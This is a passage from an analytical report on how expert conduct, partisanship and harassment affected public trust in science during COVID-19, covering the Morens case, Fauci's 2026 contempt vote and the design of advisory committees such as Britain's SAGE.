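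The signers asked protesters to wear masks and keep their distance, and asked the authorities not to use tear gas, which makes people cough. They did not claim that a good cause protected protesters from the virus. The protests seem not to have caused the surge that some feared. Dhaval Dave and colleagues examined more than 300 cities in *Black Lives Matter Protests, Social Distancing, and COVID-19* (2020) and found no evidence of faster case growth in the weeks after protests began, partly because other residents stayed home more.

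Those findings don't address the main complaint, which was about fairness. Officials had kept people from funerals and church services. Now some members of the same profession appeared to say that a gathering's purpose could justify its risk, and to approve the purpose that one party favored. In Pielke's terms, the signers acted as open issue advocates, but many people heard them as science arbiters. How much the letter reduced trust is unknown, although it came between the two Pew surveys that recorded the first fall in Republican confidence.

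### The Great Barrington Declaration

In October 2020, three professors at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration. Four days later, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Fauci and others, calling the three "fringe epidemiologists" and asking for "a quick and devastating published take down" of the declaration's premises.

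Most public health specialists thought the proposal was dangerous because vaccines were months away, many old people lived with younger relatives, and the declaration gave few details on how to protect the vulnerable while the virus spread among everyone else. A government scientist is entitled to organize a rebuttal of a proposal he thinks will kill people. The objection to Collins's email is that he also controlled the country's largest source of medical research money, and that researchers who privately doubted the restrictions could read it as a warning. At a public discussion in 2023, Collins conceded part of his critics' case, saying that people in public health "attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life" and none to the disruption of other people's lives.

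Bhattacharya and Kulldorff also joined a lawsuit that accused federal officials of pressing social media companies to suppress views like theirs. The Supreme Court rejected it in 2024 because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials caused the restrictions on their posts. The emails became public in the second half of December 2021, just after Pew finished the survey that found Republican confidence at 63%, so they cannot have caused any of the earlier fall.

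### The origin of the virus

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in The Lancet that condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Peter Daszak, who helped organize it, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. EcoHealth had passed federal research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory suspected of being the source of the virus. The statement declared no competing interests, and The Lancet did not publish a fuller disclosure until June 2021.

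In March 2020, five virologists wrote in Nature Medicine, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible." Congressional investigators later released messages in which the lead author, Kristian Andersen, told colleagues at the start of February that a laboratory escape seemed very likely. Andersen and his co-authors reply that they changed their minds as they studied more evidence, including related viruses in pangolins, as scientists should. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why they called every laboratory scenario implausible when they had little data from Wuhan.

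A natural origin remains the more common view among scientists. Many researchers think the weight of the evidence favors it (Carlson and Stein, 2026, *Former Fauci adviser Dr. David Morens pleads guilty to concealing COVID-related records*), "though far from all" do (Roebuck, 2026, *Former Fauci aide admits hiding emails to thwart pandemic inquiry*). The scientists' early confidence in a natural origin could prove correct and still have been a mistake, because it turned an open question into a test of loyalty. Until May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that people had made the virus, and by 2023 polls found that most Americans thought it had come from a laboratory.

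### The David Morens case

David Morens was a senior adviser in the office of the director of Fauci's institute from 2006 to 2022. After NIH ended the EcoHealth grant in 2020 because of allegations that the virus came from the Wuhan laboratory, Morens and two outside scientists worked to get the grant restored and to counter the allegations. They expected people to request their messages under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty*, a reprint of the prosecutors' announcement, describes a written agreement among the three to hide their correspondence by using Morens's personal Gmail account.

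Through that account, they exchanged non-public NIH information and edited letters to the agency's leaders. Morens also used it to pass information privately to a senior official at the institute. He admitted to accepting illegal gifts. One of the outside scientists sent him two bottles of wine with a note of thanks for "behind-the-scenes shenanigans". Prosecutors say Morens then named an official act that would earn the gift, writing a commentary in a leading medical journal to argue that the virus had a natural origin. Roebuck reports that records from a congressional investigation identify the sender as Daszak. By August 2026, prosecutors had charged neither Daszak nor the other scientist.

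A House committee obtained some of the emails and questioned Morens in May 2024. He apologized for mishandling records but denied trying to evade the law. In April 2026, a grand jury indicted him on charges that included falsifying or destroying records in a federal investigation, which carries up to 20 years in prison per count, according to *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland). On August 18, he pleaded guilty to a single count of conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Judge Paula Xinis set sentencing for November 12, 2026.

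Morens told the judge that the emails were politically controversial and that the public might have misread them. Earlier, Morens had described the conduct as a misguided attempt to protect Fauci from threats and to stop misinformation. That explanation is believable, since people were threatening Fauci. Morens hid the messages because people were suspicious of the grant, and once investigators found them, they became those people's best evidence.

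The prosecution had a political side. It began with a referral from Senator Rand Paul, one of Fauci's main opponents, and the Justice Department brought it while President Trump was pressing for action against Fauci's circle. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, declined to discuss Morens but told Carlson and Stein that prosecuting scientists is "a classic authoritarian tactic". Robert Fisher, a lawyer not involved in the case, thought the charges looked solid. Both can be right, because a government can choose its targets for political reasons and still find a real offense. The plea doesn't show that the virus came from a laboratory, and prosecutors did not accuse Fauci of wrongdoing. But Fauci refused to answer questions in Congress that summer, and news coverage continued to link him to the case as a result.

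The case came far too late to explain the fall in trust during 2020 and 2021. At most, it may make trust harder to recover.

### School closures and "follow the science"

Closing schools was a value judgment of the kind Pamuk describes, yet politicians in several countries promised to "follow the science", as if experts had already settled such choices. The slogan helped ministers who wanted to shift the blame, and advisors seldom objected to it.

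The American Academy of Pediatrics gave critics reason to suspect that politics had influenced its advice on schools. In late June 2020, it urged schools to plan for having students physically present, because isolation and lost teaching harm children. President Trump then demanded that schools reopen and threatened to cut their funding. On July 10, the academy issued a joint statement with two national teachers' unions and the school superintendents' association. The groups still wanted children back in class, but they stressed local health conditions and funding, and warned against reopening for political reasons. The academy could say that it had only added necessary conditions, but to a parent who wanted schools open, it looked as though the pediatricians had changed their emphasis because Trump agreed with them.

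Fauci is a poor target for blame over school closures. In November 2020, he publicly advised officials to close the bars and keep the schools open, and governors and local school boards made most of the decisions. The criticism that he claimed to speak for science is stronger. In June 2021, he told a television interviewer that attacks on him were, "quite frankly, attacks on science". Many of them were, but the remark left people who disputed a policy no way to disagree with him without rejecting science too. In early 2024, he told House investigators that the six-foot distancing rule, which had kept many classrooms half empty, "sort of just appeared". The CDC had reduced the distance for most classrooms to three feet in March 2021.

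### Macedo and Lee's case, and the critics' answers

The fullest version of these charges is *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee. They argue that the failures all arose because universities, journalists and public health agencies stopped questioning their own side.

Macedo and Lee start with pre-pandemic planning documents, including a 2019 World Health Organization report, that rated the evidence for most social restrictions as weak and warned of their costs. In March 2020, governments set these plans aside within weeks, influenced by China's lockdown and alarming models. Macedo and Lee then compare American states and find that those with stricter and longer restrictions did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines arrived. States led by Democrats kept their restrictions longer, and the costs fell hardest on children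 and on workers who couldn't work from home. Experts who raised these points, such as Bhattacharya, Gupta and Kulldorff, were treated with contempt instead of being answered with arguments. Macedo and Lee think the social and political uniformity among experts explains much of this.

Critics in public health answer that the old plans were mostly for influenza. COVID-19 has a longer incubation period, which makes it easier to trace and isolate contacts, as South Korea did successfully. They also object to the comparison of states. The virus reached New York and New Jersey before anyone knew how far it had spread, so those states had terrible death rates and strict rules, but the rules did not cause the deaths. Australia and New Zealand acted early and had very few deaths until they had vaccinated most adults. Critics also say the book uses knowledge from later years to judge decisions made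 in a few frightening weeks.

Evidence from American states partly supports each side. In a 2023 Lancet study, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared all fifty states and found that protective mandates were associated with fewer infections, and vaccination with fewer deaths.

The critics of Macedo and Lee's book answer it best on whether restrictions worked in early 2020. Their answers are weaker on the treatment of dissent, where Collins's email and the Nature Medicine paper support Macedo and Lee. The treatment of dissent also matters more for trust, since people can forgive a wrong forecast more easily than being told that no reasonable person disagrees. But Macedo and Lee focus mainly on how elites made decisions, and evidence that experts behaved badly doesn't show that their behavior caused the public to lose confidence.

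### Experiments on taking political sides

Experiments can directly measure how an expert's own conduct affects trust, and the best evidence is about open political partisanship. In October 2020, the scientific journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) tested the effects in *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19*. About 2,000 American voters read about the endorsement, and Semafor's *Nature discovers its 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden backfired* (2023) reports that a control group of the same size did not. Because Zhang assigned people to the groups at random and registered the analysis in advance, the endorsement probably caused any difference between them.

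Trump supporters who learned that Nature had endorsed Joe Biden trusted the journal much less, and they requested substantially fewer of its articles about vaccines when the researcher offered them. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly, though most of the increases could be due to chance. The endorsement changed few people's opinions of either candidate.

In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin describe a large fall in Trump supporters' trust in Nature and a considerably smaller one in their trust in American scientists. Participants answered soon after reading a message about the endorsement, so the experiment doesn't show how long either effect lasts. Nature's editors responded in 2023 that they would still endorse candidates when the occasion demanded it, because silence also does harm. Their position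 is coherent, but it amounts to conceding that the endorsement was an act of conscience and not an effective way to persuade.

Individual scientists also lose credibility when they post about politics. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Eleonora Alabrese, Francesco Capozza and Prashant Garg examined the Twitter posts of about 98,000 scientists from 2016 to 2022 and found a substantial amount of political expression. They then showed invented academic profiles to about 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists, varying the political posts in each. The politically neutral scientist was the most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more strongly political in either direction. The drop was greatest among people with opposing politics. Respondents also became less willing to read the scientist's work. The effect may be smaller outside an experiment, because real followers see hundreds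 of posts about research for every profile they evaluate.

Democrats and Republicans also disagree about whether scientists should take part in politics at all. In Pew's 2024 survey, 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans said scientists should take an active role in public policy debates. That 32-point gap is wider than the 22-point gap in confidence in scientists that Pew found that year. A scientist who campaigns for any policy is therefore doing something that most Democrats support and most Republicans don't.

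### How much can the experts' actions explain?

Nearly all of the fall in confidence was among Republicans, but supporters of both parties saw the reversal on masks and could read the same interview about herd immunity. If errors and evasions reduced trust by themselves, Democrats should have lost some too. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence did fall after 2020, but only to slightly below its pre-pandemic level, so this looks more like the end of a temporary rise.

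The protest letter, Nature's endorsement of Biden and the academy's joint statement on schools are better candidates, because each could offend one party and please the other. But few Americans read open letters by epidemiologists or editorials in Nature. Most would have heard of them only from a politician or broadcaster who wanted to make them angry. Zhang found that even people who learned of the endorsement lost much less trust in scientists generally than in the journal.

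The experts' actions probably explain a modest part of the fall in trust on their own, and a larger part in combination with partisan commentary. Nobody has separated the two effects, and it may not be possible, because a political attack works better when the accusation is true. The experts' share should not be put too low, since party cues are unlikely to fully explain the steep fall in strong trust in Britain. That fall may reflect the experts' conduct, but it may equally reflect exhaustion after the pandemic or the behavior of ministers who said they were following the science.

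## What happened to advisors who became targets?

As trust in scientists fell, some advisors received death threats, lost their jobs or lived under police guard. Estimates of the share of scientists and officials who suffered abuse range from under a quarter to about four-fifths.

### Why the figures differ

In 2021, the journal Nature surveyed scientists who had talked to the media about COVID-19, and 321 replied, most of them in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* (Van Noorden, 2021) reports that 15% had received death threats and 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence. The following year, the journal Science sent a similar survey to 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19, and 510 responded. Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic*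 reports that 38% of them had experienced at least one type of attack, and two respondents had moved to a safe house. By comparison, 81% of Nature's respondents had received at least occasional personal attacks.

Neither journal had a random sample, because the scientists chose whether to reply. Someone who has received death threats has more reason to answer a survey about harassment, which would make the figures too high, but a frightened or exhausted scientist might delete the invitation, which would make them too low. About 5% of the researchers Science surveyed replied, so the error could be large in either direction. The 38% who reported an attack were about 194 people. If none of the 9,075 researchers who didn't reply had been attacked, the true share would be 2%, and if all of them had been, it would be 97%. Neither extreme is believable, but 38% is accurate for the whole group only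 if the people who replied were typical of it.

The samples also differed. Everyone in Nature's had spoken publicly, while many in Science's had only published papers. Science found more harassment among researchers who got more attention on social media, in the news or as policy advisers. It was especially common among those who publicly opposed using the drug ivermectin against COVID-19 when there was no good evidence that it worked. The rate also depends on the period covered. When the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes Science, asked its members about their whole careers, 51% reported some harassment.

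Surveys of American public health staff show a similar pattern. *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* cites a 2021 survey in which 23% of public health workers said people had bullied, threatened or harassed them over their jobs. In surveys of public health leaders, the figure was about 40%. No single percentage is reliable, but all these surveys suggest that the most visible people got the most abuse.

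### The local officials who left

Ward, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, studied American health officials from March 2020 to January 2021. The national association of local health departments surveyed all 2,430 departments, and 583 replied. Of these, 57% reported harassment of their leaders, their staff or the department as a whole, and 9% reported threats to the safety of the leader or the leader's family. Ward and colleagues caution that the worst-affected departments may have been the most eager to reply or the least able to find the time.

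They also searched news reports and other public sources and found 222 officials who had left their posts. Of these, 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 lost their jobs and 24 left in other ways. Reports of harassment accompanied 36% of these departures, but threats alone rarely seem to have driven people out. Of the 30 officials in the news reports who had received direct threats, 20 stayed. Many who resigned said instead that politicians had disregarded their expertise. Others described underfunded departments and neighbors who once trusted them but now treated them as villains.

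Politicians did some of the harassing themselves. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States* (Glenn, Keogh and Aldridge, 2026) analyzed 50 newspaper articles describing 87 incidents, and counted 28 violent threats and eight violent acts by members of the public, and 11 firings by officials in authority. In Colorado, a Republican leader posted health officials' names and home addresses in a Facebook group. Tennessee fired the medical director of its vaccine program, Michelle Fiscus, who sued, saying the state had punished her for encouraging adolescents to get vaccinated. Newspapers prefer dramatic stories, so these counts can't show how common each kind of incident was.

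Glenn and colleagues suggest that elected officials fired their health officers to redirect public anger, which was easier than defending unpopular restrictions. This is plausible for some of the firings, but the researchers inferred it from news articles and didn't interview the politicians.

### Anthony Fauci

Fauci was the public face of the American response, and by April 2020 the government had given him a security detail because of threats. In 2022, a federal judge sentenced a West Virginia man to 37 months in prison for emails threatening to kill Fauci and his family.

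Fauci's main opponent in Congress was Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, who accused him of lying to Congress about research in Wuhan. In 2021, Fauci had testified that NIH never funded "gain-of-function" research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The term can broadly mean any experiment that gives a virus a new ability, or narrowly mean only experiments that could make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH had funded bat coronavirus research at the institute through EcoHealth Alliance. In 2024, a senior NIH official, Lawrence Tabak, told a House subcommittee that this was gain-of-function research in the broad sense. Fauci says he meant the narrow one. Paul can fairly complain that the answer misled people, but that doesn't prove Fauci lied. Neergaard and Swenson (2026), in *RFK says he found Fauci's diary in government archives*, report that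 in 2024 a Republican-led subcommittee found no evidence linking Fauci to wrongdoing.

On January 19, 2025, President Biden pardoned Fauci for any federal offense he might have committed since January 1, 2014, although nobody had charged him with one. Within a week, President Trump had ended Fauci's government security detail.

In 2026, Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, asked Fauci for an interview. According to a letter from Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, Fauci handed over thousands of emails and text messages and agreed to the interview, but withdrew when Paul refused to let Democratic staff take part (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2026). Paul then subpoenaed Fauci and released more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's pandemic diary shortly before the hearing.

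At the hearing on July 29, 2026, Fauci read an opening statement and then invoked the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves. *'All He Had to Do Was Tell the Truth'* (Lucas, 2026) counted 111 refusals. Fauci declined even to say what day of the week it was. In *Why was Fauci held in contempt for pleading the 5th* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026), law professor Frank Bowman said Fauci's lawyers had probably advised this because answering some questions might have cost him the right to refuse others.

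On August 6, the committee voted along party lines to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress. Paul argued that the pardon had removed any risk of federal prosecution, and with it Fauci's right to stay silent. Republicans cited *Brown v. Walker*, an 1896 case in which the Supreme Court said that a pardoned witness can no longer claim that right. Paul also argued that Fauci had given up the right by making an opening statement.

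Fauci replied that Paul had repeatedly promised to see him "behind bars" and wanted him to say something that would make that possible. Tucker (2026) explains in *Fauci contempt vote opens door to DOJ prosecution* that the pardon did not cover anything he said at the hearing, so prosecutors could have charged him over any statement they thought false. The pardon also did not protect him from state charges, and 17 state attorneys general had told Congress in February 2025 that they were ready to investigate him.

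The legal question is whether Fauci faced a "real and appreciable" danger of prosecution, and his position looks stronger. Peters points out that the witness in *Brown v. Walker* had full immunity for his testimony, and Fauci did not. Paul had also undercut his own argument in July 2025, when he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Biden had personally authorized the pardon, and to prosecute Fauci if Biden hadn't. If the pardon might be invalid, Fauci had reason to fear federal charges as well.

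On Fauci's opening statement, Peters cites Lois Lerner, a tax official who denied wrongdoing before a House committee in 2013 and then refused to answer questions. The Justice Department declined to prosecute her, and Fauci's statement did not deny wrongdoing.

Paul's supporters can still reasonably say that Fauci, who led a federal research institute for 38 years, owes the public an explanation. But he had already given several days of sworn interviews about the pandemic, and a contempt charge punishes a witness without producing answers. The committee could have asked a court to grant Fauci immunity and then required him to testify, but Paul had not sought immunity for him before the vote.

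The push for a prosecution soon slowed. The Senate normally votes on a contempt resolution before it goes to the Justice Department, and Paul did not have the 60 votes he needed. He said he would send the case to the department directly, and a department spokesperson told AP (2026) on the day of the committee's vote that the referral had arrived. Ross Garber, a lawyer who represents people under government investigation, told Ramirez Uribe that a court would probably reject such a case. Paul then tried a procedure that goes through the vice president when Congress is not in session. Mediaite's *GOP Push to Prosecute Fauci Stalls* relays a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials doubted this would work either, and that Trump had not yet decided what he wanted.

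The Justice Department had not yet decided whether to prosecute Anthony Fauci for contempt when Brandenburg (2026) argued against it in *Anthony Fauci and the Justice Department* on September 21. A conviction could bring up to a year in prison. The attorneys general of Florida, West Virginia and Louisiana have also said they are issuing subpoenas to Fauci, who is 85.

### Advisors in other countries

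In June 2021, two men grabbed Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a London park and filmed it. Whitty had appeared at televised briefings throughout the pandemic. One man received a suspended sentence for assault, and the other received an eight-week jail sentence.

The Belgian virologist Marc Van Ranst, who advised his government and often appeared on television, was in far more danger. In May 2021, Jürgen Conings, a soldier already on a terrorism watch list, took rocket launchers and a submachine gun from a barracks, left threatening letters, and waited near Van Ranst's house. Police moved Van Ranst and his family to a safe house, where he kept giving interviews while hundreds of police and soldiers searched for Conings. Tens of thousands of people joined a Facebook group supporting Conings before his body was found in a forest in June.

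People who opposed restrictions received threats too. In Sweden, people sent death threats to Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, who had advised against a lockdown. Bhattacharya says he received death threats after the Great Barrington Declaration. Tegnell and Van Ranst gave their governments very different advice, so the content of the advice alone can't explain the threats. Each man had become the best-known face of his country's policy.

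### The shooting at the CDC

On August 8, 2025, a gunman fired at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta from across the street. Nearly 200 bullets hit the buildings. He killed David Rose, a police officer who responded, and then shot himself. Investigators found writings in which he objected to COVID-19 vaccines, and he had blamed a vaccine for his depression.

After a gunman attacked the CDC, more than 750 current and former federal health employees signed a letter accusing Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, of endangering them by spreading false claims. Kennedy's department accused the signers of politicizing a tragedy and said he stood by CDC staff. One attack by a suicidal man is weak evidence about the effect of any politician's words. But staying out of the news would not have protected the staff, because the gunman attacked a workplace of thousands,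 most of them unknown to the public.

### How attacks on one person affect everyone else

Most people see the person who announces a policy but not the meetings where officials make it. A Milwaukee health official interviewed in *Navigating misinformation and political polarization of COVID-19* described becoming "a sort of lightning rod" for anger about lost freedoms and the economy. Ward and colleagues found that rural officials often had to represent rules they had no authority to make. Something similar happened to Fauci. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Chairman Paul's Contempt Resolution Against Anthony Fauci Advances Out of Committee* (2026), Senator Paul lists closed businesses, vaccine mandates and lost years of school among the harms of the pandemic. Governors, employers and school boards, not Fauci, made many of those decisions.

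Once people identify a policy with one person, they can attack the policy by discrediting that person. This is easier than arguing about the policy. Judging whether school closures were worthwhile takes data on infections and learning, but anyone can form an opinion about whether a man looks dishonest. The July 29 hearing was mainly about Fauci's honesty. It ran for about three hours without a single answer, so it could not help Congress decide what to do in the next pandemic.

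Defenders of an expert can also make the mistake of keeping the debate on that person. More than 150 scientists did this, understandably, when they signed a letter calling on politicians to end the "witch-hunts" against Fauci.

Other experts who see the attacks may decide to stay quiet. Times Higher Education reports that, in Nature's survey, the scientists who were attacked most were less willing to speak to the media afterward. The Medical Republic's *Scientists endure a pandemic of abuse* describes many scientists as reluctant to speak publicly for fear of abuse. Still, most respondents to Nature's survey described their dealings with the media as positive. The survey may understate withdrawal, because scientists who had stopped speaking publicly were probably less likely to answer a journal's invitation. It also measured what people said they would do, and nobody has followed a group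 of experts over time to see how many stopped speaking publicly.

NACCHO, the association that surveyed the local health departments, found a link between harassment and health workers' intention to leave their jobs. Ward and colleagues cite research on federal employees in which people who faced intimidation as well as ostracism and undermining were 1.8 times as likely to intend to resign. People who intend to resign often stay, which fits Ward and colleagues' finding that most of the officials who received threats did not leave.

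Fauci's silence at the hearing was also a kind of withdrawal. Peters warned that future witnesses would cite the contempt vote as a reason not to appear before Congress. If he is right, the senators who most wanted answers about Wuhan have made other witnesses less likely to provide them.

### What protected people

Few of the harassed researchers in Science's survey got help from their employers: 8% received technological support, 7% legal support, 6% mental health support and 5% security. AI risk experts who speak publicly may also have to rely on their employers for protection, since few hold government posts.

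Police protection has the clearest record of helping, although the evidence consists of individual cases. It kept Van Ranst away from an armed man who was looking for him. In CIDRAP's *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic*, Jeffrey Duchin, a Seattle-area health officer, said that he had good support from the county sheriff and that threats against him had since fallen markedly, though they might have fallen anyway as the pandemic receded. Protection that depends on political goodwill can also be withdrawn, as Fauci's was when the presidency changed hands.

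Support from colleagues may help people stay in their jobs. Glenn and colleagues found 25 examples of officials working with partners, many of whom encouraged each other. Sherri Young, a West Virginia health officer who resigned, still called her coworkers' support "incredible". But Glenn and colleagues found no case of officials working with a group that was suspicious of them, though doing so might have reduced the hostility itself.

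Ward and colleagues recommend training officials to handle political conflict, setting up systems for reporting harassment, and strengthening legal protections. The proposals are sensible, but the researchers did not test them. Colorado strengthened its legal protections in 2021 by making it a crime to post a public health worker's personal information online when doing so creates an imminent threat to the worker's safety.

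## Which designs of advisory committee worked in the pandemic?

Open meetings and early publication have the most support from the evidence, but neither protects a committee for long if one politician can dismiss all its members. No government tested one design against another, so the evidence comes from official inquiries, comparisons between countries and a few episodes in which a single feature visibly mattered. The way governments organized scientific advice affected how much of it the public saw and how easily ministers could use it to avoid responsibility for their decisions. Advisors who became targets rarely had much say in these arrangements.

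### Eight choices

Anyone who sets up an advisory body makes at least eight choices, deliberately or by default:

- Who frames the question. Scientists who are asked how to slow an epidemic will give different advice from scientists who are asked whether the cost of slowing it is worth paying.
- Who appoints and removes members. Whoever has this power can change the advice without having to argue against it.
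- Which fields the members come from. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections an open school will cause, but not how much children lose when it closes.
- Who else is in the room. Officials who hear the discussion can explain it to ministers, but scientists may speak less freely in front of them.
- What the body publishes, and when.
- How it records dissent. Minutes can give a single agreed view, a count of votes or the minority's reasons.
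- Whether it recommends a course or lays out options, which is the line between Pielke's issue advocate and honest broker.
- Who speaks in public.

The table compares four bodies on these choices. The column for ACIP, the American vaccine committee, describes it as it worked until June 2025.

| Choice | SAGE (Britain) | White House task force | Public Health Agency (Sweden) | ACIP (United States) |
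|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who frames the question | Government departments and the two chairs | The White House | Mostly the agency itself | The CDC and the committee's working groups |
| Who appoints and removes | The chief scientific adviser invites participants | The president | The government appoints the director-general, who runs the staff | The health secretary |
| Fields | Medicine, epidemiology, virology, modeling, behavioral science | Public health, security, transport, economic policy | Epidemiology and public health | Vaccines, pediatrics, infectious disease, public health |
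| Others in the room | Officials and some political aides, as observers | Politicians, as full members | Agency staff | Medical societies without a vote, and the public online |
| Publication | Minutes from May 29, 2020 | No regular minutes | Guidance, reports and frequent briefings | Live meetings, data and votes |
| Dissent | One consensus view, with levels of confidence | Leaks and interviews | No formal record | Named votes |
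| Recommends or lays out options | Assesses the effects of options | Recommends to the president | Issues its own recommendations and advises the government | Votes on recommendations to the CDC director |
| Who speaks in public | The two chairs, beside ministers | The president, the vice president and officials | The state epidemiologist | Members, in open session |

Death rates can't show which of these designs was best, because countries also differed in when the virus arrived, how many old people lived with their families and whether leaders took the advice they got. ACIP, unlike the others, dealt only with vaccines. And comparing four bodies that differ in eight ways can't show which differences mattered. Evidence about particular failures and their causes is more useful.

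### SAGE

SAGE had existed for years, but officials designed it for short emergencies. Between January 2020 and February 2022 it met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists contributed, according to *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025), a report by the chair of the official UK COVID-19 Inquiry. SAGE was supposed to give ministers a single consensus view of the science, not to make policy.

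SAGE's worst failure was that it did not model a lockdown until the middle of March 2020. The Inquiry's summary of its findings, which a local news blog reposted as East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), says that ministers told SAGE little about what they were trying to achieve, and that participants assumed no government would accept a lockdown. Ministers, meanwhile, were waiting for scientists to tell them what was necessary. The Inquiry cites modeling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July 2020. That figure depends on the assumptions of one model, but the mistake was serious even if the true number was much smaller.

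The scientists were also wrong about the virus, so better framing would not have fixed everything. The BBC reported that Vallance, who chaired SAGE, admitted it had been "wrong" to think limited restrictions could steer the epidemic precisely. When SAGE changed its view, it did so quickly. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, all four UK governments received "clear and compelling" advice to lock down. Ministers' use of the advice also improved. Between March and May 2020, Vallance often could not tell how the advice was reaching the ministerial groups that made decisions. After a simpler set of committees replaced those groups, he found that officials asked better questions.

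SAGE's chairs recruited through their existing networks and relied on people who could take time off their normal jobs. They quickly gathered strong epidemiologists and modelers, but left gaps in expertise. SAGE's behavioral science group had advised on communication in earlier years, but in February 2020 officials removed the subject from its remit on the grounds that communication was the government's business. Separate behavioral teams worked in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street. Hallett concludes that this overlap left nobody clearly accountable for some advice, including the claim that people would suffer "behavioural fatigue" if restrictions began too early. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modeling group, said links between the modelers and the behavioral scientists were "non-existent initially". Researchers noticed the same separation in Britain's response to mpox in 2022.

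SAGE included few economists. The government took economic advice separately and published far less of it, and the Inquiry found little sign that ministers received substantial economic modeling. So when ministers said they were "following the science", they gave the impression that SAGE alone had determined the policy. The Inquiry thinks this may have contributed to the threats against scientists, which is plausible, though no one has measured the effect.

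Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, found SAGE's advice poorly suited to Scottish conditions and had no way to question its members, so she had a Scottish group set up. The chief medical officer, who was supposed to carry that group's advice to ministers, attended only 8 of its 40 meetings in 2020. Northern Ireland had no equivalent body until late April 2020. The scientist who set it up had been on sick leave from mid-February to late March, and nobody else created one while he was away, so one person's illness delayed the advice.

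### Political aides and late minutes

In April 2020, the Guardian revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended SAGE meetings with Ben Warner, a data scientist who had worked with him on the Brexit campaign. Downing Street replied that they were there to listen and sometimes ask questions. Under SAGE's rules, participants debated the science, while observers could only ask questions or clarify a point, and then reported to their own departments. Hallett considers this distinction necessary. An aide who hears scientists disagree will probably understand the uncertainty better than one who reads a summary.

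But some people who attended told the Guardian that the aides had influenced the discussion. Outsiders could not check this because the government had not published a list of participants, and it did not release the first minutes until May 29, more than four months after the first meeting. The secrecy made a debatable practice look like a scandal, and it made it hard for other scientists to find mistakes during the weeks when SAGE was not modeling a lockdown.

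Publication later changed the politics of the advice. On September 21, 2020, SAGE listed a short national lockdown, or "circuit breaker", among the measures ministers should consider introducing at once. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, instead announced a milder system of regional rules on October 12. SAGE's minutes came out that evening. The next day, the leader of the opposition called for a circuit breaker, and by the end of the month Johnson had ordered a lockdown. Rising infections would probably have forced him to act anyway, but people could now see that the government had departed from its scientists' advice, so he could no longer say that he was only following the science.

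SAGE was more open about money. Participants had to declare any relevant interests, and officials listed these in the Government Office for Science's *SAGE COVID-19 register of participants’ interests*. A similar register would have revealed Peter Daszak's undeclared connection to the Wuhan laboratory before The Lancet published his statement.

### Independent SAGE

David King, a former chief scientific adviser, launched Independent SAGE in May 2020. Its scientists streamed some of their meetings on YouTube and published all their advice. Opposition parties used its reports to criticize the government and propose alternatives.

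*COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* credits the rival group with pushing the official one to share more of its evidence. That is plausible, but the rival group was less than a month old when the official group's first minutes appeared, and journalists and members of parliament had also been asking for them. The rival group gave the public a second opinion, but it was a flawed model for others because its members were issue advocates. They campaigned for policies, including an attempt to eliminate the virus from Britain, under a name that made the group sound like a neutral check on the official committee. Having two groups called SAGE must also have confused many people.

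### What the Inquiry recommended

Hallett concluded that SAGE "did work well" and did not need fundamental change. Her recommendations on advice deal mostly with the weaknesses above:

- The Government Office for Science should keep a register of willing experts and refresh it through open calls for applications.
- Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland should have representatives at SAGE from the start of an emergency.
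- Governments should routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice, and the minutes of expert groups, at the earliest opportunity unless there is a good reason not to.
- Participants should have clear terms of appointment, payment when the work takes them away from their jobs, and advice on personal and online security.
- Northern Ireland's chief medical officer should be an independent advisor without managerial duties in the health department.

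In its *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (Cabinet Office, March 2026), the government accepted most of this in principle. It had already changed the rules on attendance, and it promised to update the terms for participants by 2027. Its commitments on recruitment and publication are weaker. Open calls are a "longer-term ambition", because officials would have to assess many applications. SAGE's guidance now says that minutes will come out "as and when appropriate", and the response lets the government of the day weigh the risks of publishing against several factors, including public opinion. This brings back the problem of 2020. A government is most tempted to delay minutes that would embarrass it, which are the ones the public most needs to see.

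### The White House task force

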